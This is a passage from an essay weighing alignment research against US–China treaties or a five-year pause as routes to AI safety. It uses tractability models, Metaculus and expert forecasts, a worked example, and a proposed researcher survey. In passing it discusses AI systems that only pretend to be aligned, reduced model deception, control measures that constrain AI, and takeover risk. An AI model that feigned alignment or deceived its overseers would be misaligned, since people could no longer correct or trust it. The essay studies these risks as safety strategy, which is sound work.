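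Finally, a fair comparison needs the same kind of evidence for both routes. One can judge a plan by its base rate, meaning how often similar plans have succeeded, or by looking closely at the plan itself. Someone who judges treaties by their average record and alignment by a recent encouraging experiment has applied the harsher method only to treaties. A fair comparison would make four estimates, using both methods for both routes. A preference for alignment is fairly solid if alignment looks better by both methods. If it looks better only when the methods are mixed, the preference comes from the choice of evidence.

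### Measuring tractability

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on choosing careers, has a standard way of comparing the next unit of effort on different problems. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* divides the good done by an extra person or dollar into scale, solvability and neglectedness. Written as a formula, it is

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar).

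80,000 Hours defines solvability, also called tractability, as the share of a problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling the resources might remove between 10 and 100 percent of the damage from an easy problem, but only 1 percent from a hard one.

The formula helps to separate neglectedness from tractability, which people confuse. If few people work on detecting hidden training runs, doubling their number takes few additional people, so the problem is neglected, but it may or may not be tractable. Someone who argues that progress could be fast because hardly anyone has worked on the problem should not count the small number of workers toward both neglectedness and tractability.

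A problem that nobody has ever solved is hard to measure this way. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can't guess even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. He says political change, for instance by lobbying, might also belong in this category, so his method could apply to both routes.

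He assumes that each problem has a difficulty D. Spending less than D solves none of the problem, and spending D solves all of it. Since nobody knows D, he suggests a distribution that is "log-uniform" between a smallest plausible value *x* and a largest plausible value *y*. This gives every doubling the same chance of success. The chance of solving the problem with *z* resources is then

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*),

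where ln is the natural logarithm. If the largest plausible difficulty is a thousand times the smallest, each doubling solves the problem with probability ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10 percent.

In this model, past failure lowers the chance that a given total effort will be enough, but it can raise the chance that the next doubling will succeed. Suppose D lies between 1 and 1,000, and people have already spent 10 without success. The chance that a total of 100 will be enough falls from 67 percent to 50 percent, but the chance that the next doubling will succeed rises from 10 percent to 15 percent, because failure has ruled out only the lowest values of D. So twenty years without a solution to alignment is a reason to lower the overall odds of finding one, but not necessarily a reason to expect less from further work.

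Cotton-Barratt warns that people usually learn more from failure than this. They may see, for example, that no solution is close. He also notes that one part of a problem may contain nearly all of its difficulty, so that solving the other parts helps only a little. MIRI makes this complaint about most alignment research.

The logarithmic model also supports an argument that tractability varies less than people think. The argument assumes that the next doubling of resources has a 10 percent chance of solving a typical problem. If a problem were ten times more tractable, one doubling would almost certainly solve it, and few important problems that easy remain. If it were ten times less tractable, ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, would give only about a 10 percent chance. With that much, humanity could probably do better even at building a Mars colony or settling the Riemann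 hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture in mathematics. Most problems worth considering should therefore lie within a hundredfold range, from a 1 percent chance per doubling to nearly 100 percent.

So a researcher who thinks alignment is thousands of times more tractable than a treaty is making a very strong claim. But the argument has exceptions. A problem may be impossible to solve, or nobody may have any idea how to approach it, which is why physicists don't work on teleportation. Returns may also not be logarithmic. When COVID-19 appeared, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither amount could have paid for doses for billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a lot.

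A treaty may have a threshold below which effort achieves nothing, since an inspection system can't work without registries, trained staff and the consent of at least two governments. Cotton-Barratt allows for this case, in which a task of unknown difficulty also requires a large, predictable amount of routine work. Alignment may have a threshold as well, if the theory researchers need is far beyond current methods. A skeptic of either route has to say which exception applies.

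### What the forecasters say

Metaculus, a website that scores people on the accuracy of their forecasts, has questions about both routes. In June 2026, 218 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* gave OpenAI a 1 percent chance of announcing a solution to superintelligence alignment by June 30, 2027, the end of the four years it originally allowed itself. That month, 144 forecasters gave a 9 percent chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029, according to the related questions listed with Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026*.

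The 1 percent and 9 percent forecasts cover different events and periods, so they don't show that coordination is nine times as likely to succeed. The 1 percent is the chance that one company would announce a complete solution within about a year, and the company had already disbanded the team working on it. The 9 percent is the chance of an agreement to limit development within two and a half years, and such an agreement could fall far short of a halt. The 9 percent forecast also predates the September summit between Trump and Xi.

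Metaculus has a better alignment question, which doesn't depend on OpenAI. On *Will the control problem be solved*, the median of 212 forecasters was a 1 percent chance that anyone would solve it before "weak" AGI is created. The mean was 4.5 percent, so a minority was much more hopeful. *AI safety and timelines*, also from Metaculus, explains that the control problem includes methods other than alignment, such as constraining what an AI can do. But weak AGI may arrive well before superintelligence, so researchers could miss this deadline and still solve the problem in time.

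Forecasts of an AI treaty vary a great deal from one question to another. In January 2025, 19 people on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35 percent chance that the United States and China would sign one by 2030, and a 71 percent chance by 2040. In July, the odds on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) were 19 percent and 40 percent. By August, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave 16 percent by 2030. Governments sometimes sign treaties without ratifying them, so a forecaster could reasonably think signing more likely than becoming a party. But with so few forecasters, a few changes of mind could also have caused much of the drop. A treaty that only monitored AI would count even if the race continued.

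The closest match to a halt is a question on Manifold, a play-money betting site. Mantic's copy of the question shows nine traders giving a 23 percent chance to an enforced international moratorium on frontier AGI by the end of 2033. Forecasters on Metaculus gave nearly the same chance, 25 percent, to a mere monitoring treaty by 2035. The Manifold estimate is high partly because the rules would also count a moratorium that one coalition imposed on others, but nine traders are too few to take the number seriously.

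In another Metaculus question, *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), forecasters predict what share of experts will consider the alignment techniques of the time sufficient. The median was 30.6 percent in July 2025. Metaculus showed 40.6 percent that September and 19.8 percent by June 2026. These are predictions of expert opinion, not the odds that alignment will succeed. If everyone were sure that exactly a fifth of experts would be satisfied, the forecast would be 20 percent, whatever the chance that the techniques worked.

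The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) caused a similar confusion. LEAP is the Institute's panel of experts. A reader noticed that a report had presented the panel's guess about its own future opinions as a probability. The Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say, by 2030, that AI most closely matches the "rapid" scenario.

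In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), both the median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. That is much higher than any of the Metaculus treaty forecasts for that date, but one government can impose such a restriction alone, and it need not slow development. Only restrictions on initial releases count, so the export controls imposed in June on two models that Anthropic had already released did not.

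The published results include no matching forecast for alignment, but the panel's method could produce one. The median expert on the panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. The Institute could ask the same panel to estimate that chance with and without a five-year pause, and with and without faster alignment research. No public forecasts for the two routes yet match in both definition and deadline.

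### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody should read them as forecasts. Suppose alignment needs D years of work at today's pace, and D is log-uniform between 1 and 100. It is then as likely to need between 1 and 10 years as between 10 and 100. Suppose also that developers will build superintelligence in three years, whether or not anyone has solved alignment. The chance that researchers finish first is

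ln 3 / ln 100 = 23.9 percent.

If donors could make alignment research 20 percent faster, researchers would fit 3.6 years of work into the three years, and their chance of success would rise to 27.8 percent. If governments agreed to a five-year pause and research continued at its original pace, researchers would have eight years, and their chance would rise to 45.2 percent.

The pause is worth much more, but nobody can buy a certain pause. A campaign can only make one more likely. To match the faster research, the campaign would have to raise the chance of a pause by

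ln(3.6/3) / ln(8/3) = 0.186,

or 18.6 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 23.6 percent. For small changes there is a simple rule: making research 1 percent faster is worth about as much as adding one point to the chance of a pause.

The range of D doesn't appear in that last equation because a wider range shrinks both gains in the same proportion. With D between 1 and 1,000, the faster research adds 2.6 points and the pause adds 14.2, and the ratio is still 0.186. This holds as long as the range includes all the times in the comparison, here from three years to eight. Two people can therefore disagree widely about how hard alignment might be and still value the two efforts in the same proportion. Within this range, pessimism about alignment isn't a reason to prefer treaties, though pessimists often treat it as one.

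It becomes a reason when the range leaves out some of those times. Someone like Garriga-Alonso, who according to Transformer thinks current strategies will be enough, might put D between 1 and 4. On that estimate, the chance of success is already 79.2 percent, and the pause gives researchers four years more than the longest time in that range. The campaign then has to raise the chance of a pause by 63 percentage points to match the faster research.

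A pessimist might put D between 5 and 500. Neither 3 years nor 3.6 would then be enough, so the faster research would not help. A pause would give a 10.2 percent chance of success, so even a campaign that makes a pause slightly more likely would be better. Scher and colleagues, who believe developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, are closer to this position.

| Assumptions | Chance of success | With research 20% faster | With a five-year pause | Rise in the chance of a pause that equals the faster research |
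|---|---|---|---|---|
| D from 1 to 100, 3 years left | 23.9% | 27.8% | 45.2% | 18.6 points |
| D from 1 to 4, 3 years left | 79.2% | 92.4% | 100% | 63 points |
| D from 5 to 500, 3 years left | 0% | 0% | 10.2% | Any rise is better |
| D from 1 to 100, 3 years left, research at half speed during the pause | 23.9% | 27.8% | 37.0% | 30 points |
| D from 1 to 100, 10 years left | 50.0% | 54.0% | 58.8% | 45 points |
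| D from 1 to 100, 24 years left | 69.0% | 73.0% | 73.1% | 96 points |

Research might slow during a pause, because researchers would have only existing models to work with. If research ran at half speed, a five-year pause would add only two and a half years of work, and the campaign would need to add 30 points.

The deadline matters even more. With ten years left the figure is 45 points, and with 24 years left, roughly the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast for AGI, it is 96. Five more years are a great help to someone who has three, but for someone who has 24 they are only about as useful as working 20 percent faster. A researcher who expects superintelligence to take decades therefore has a good reason to prefer alignment research over a campaign for a five-year pause, and a much stronger one than a researcher who expects it in three years.

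A campaign could also backfire. If a backlash brought superintelligence forward by half a year, researchers would have two and a half years, and their chance of success would drop by 4 points to 19.9 percent. Faster research would raise it by the same number of points, because 3/2.5 and 3.6/3 are both 1.2. Ignoring costs, the campaign would still be worth trying unless a backlash was more than about 5.4 times as likely as a pause. With a 30 percent chance of a backlash, the campaign would need to raise the chance of a pause by about 24 points, instead of 18.6, to match the faster research.

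Most of the argument about the two routes therefore comes down to a few estimates:

- whether alignment is nearly solved, out of reach in the time left, or somewhere in the wide space between
- how long developers will take to build superintelligence
- how well alignment research would go during a pause
- how much faster a given budget would make that research
- how much the same budget would add to the chance of a pause, and to the chance of a backlash

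People who say only that treaties are unrealistic have addressed part of the last item. They may be right that $100 million would add less than one percentage point to the chance of a pause. But they also need to estimate how much $100 million would speed up alignment research, and few people have tried.

The model is unfair to alignment in one respect, because it counts the benefit of a short pause but not of a partial solution to alignment. A one-year pause adds 6.2 points, while spending less than D on alignment solves nothing. A method that kept most systems under control but failed on some would be valuable in reality, but the model assigns it no value.

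The model also leaves out cheating. If a secret project reached superintelligence two years into the pause, researchers would have had five years in total, and the campaign would need to add 36 points instead of 18.6. This adjustment accounts for the lost research time, but not for the danger that the cheaters would be less careful than the developers who stopped, and might not use an alignment method even if one existed.

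A pause that never ends doesn't fit the model either. One writer who worries about this outcome gives a 10 to 50 percent chance that society will impose open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. The model treats a permanent halt only as more time for researchers, but a halt could also prevent a takeover even if nobody ever solved alignment, and it could deprive people of whatever benefits safe AI might bring. Whether that is a success depends on values, so no estimate of feasibility can settle it.

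The model makes two other questionable assumptions. It treats disaster as certain if alignment is late, which many experts reject. It also treats the chance of a pause as independent of D, although leaders who learn that alignment is harder than they thought have more reason to agree to stop.

### A survey that could detect a double standard

Existing surveys haven't asked the same researchers to estimate the feasibility of both routes in the same terms. A better survey would take each researcher about an hour. It could begin with a test of how they treat evidence, before the other questions reveal the test's purpose.

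The organizers would randomly divide the respondents into two groups and give each a short report on a detection method. In both reports, the method caught 85 percent of violations in small trials, and nobody has tried it against an opponent more resourceful than its designers, who expect to need five more years. One group would read that the method detects AI systems that only pretend to be aligned, and the other that it detects training runs a government has hidden. Each person would then estimate the chance that the method will work at full scale and say whether it deserves more money.

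Since the evidence is the same, a large gap between the groups would suggest that respondents demand more from one route. It wouldn't prove this, because someone might know a good reason why hidden training runs are harder to find than hidden motives. So the organizers should ask for reasons, then show each respondent the other version and ask whether the same reasons apply.

If estimates typically vary by 25 points from person to person, the survey would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point gap. AE Studio reached about 125 alignment researchers, enough to detect a gap of about 13 points if split into two groups. The organizers should recruit beyond LessWrong and include treaty campaigners and people who have left the field.

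The next part would collect the estimates in the worked example. Respondents would give a date for superintelligence, the shortest and longest times that alignment might plausibly take, and the pace of research during a pause. They would also estimate what a funder would achieve by spending an extra $100 million entirely on alignment research, or entirely on a campaign for a five-year pause by the United States and China. Then they would say how they would divide the money between the two.

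Suppose a respondent expects superintelligence in three years and thinks $100 million would either make alignment research 2 percent faster or, if spent on a campaign for a pause, make a pause four percentage points more likely. By the simple rule, the campaign is worth about twice as much. If the respondent still gives all the money to alignment, the organizers would point out the mismatch. The respondent might legitimately cite cheating or the fear of a permanent halt, which the model leaves out, or might revise an estimate. But if many respondents lowered their estimate for the campaign to match their choice, without a new reason, that would be good evidence of a double standard. The organizers would also point out the mismatch to treaty supporters whose estimates favored research.

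A fair comparison would need carefully worded questions. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* put quick questions to a forum and to a panel of 15 alignment researchers. A note rightly explained that one question was about where the next dollar is best spent, not which area matters more. But one participant said they had changed an answer after learning from a comment what a question meant. Another suggested clarifying every question until it could appear on the forecasting site Metaculus. The organizers worried that this would put people off, which is a fair concern for a five-minute poll but less so for a survey of specialists.

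Finally, a fair comparison would ask what would change people's minds. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't, and looked for the questions whose answers would most change each side's forecasts. The worried group's most important questions tended to be about alignment research, while the skeptics' were more often about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. In related work, the institute ranked questions by how much their answers would shift a forecast.

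The survey could use the same method for both routes. Respondents would estimate how much their odds that alignment succeeds would rise if a new training method halved deception in the next generation of models, and how much their odds that coordination succeeds would rise if inspectors found nine out of ten hidden training runs in a trial. Some people would raise their odds for alignment after one good experiment but could name no result that would raise their odds for coordination. Others would do the reverse. Before collecting answers, the organizers should decide how large a difference counts as a double standard, and they should use the same threshold for both groups.
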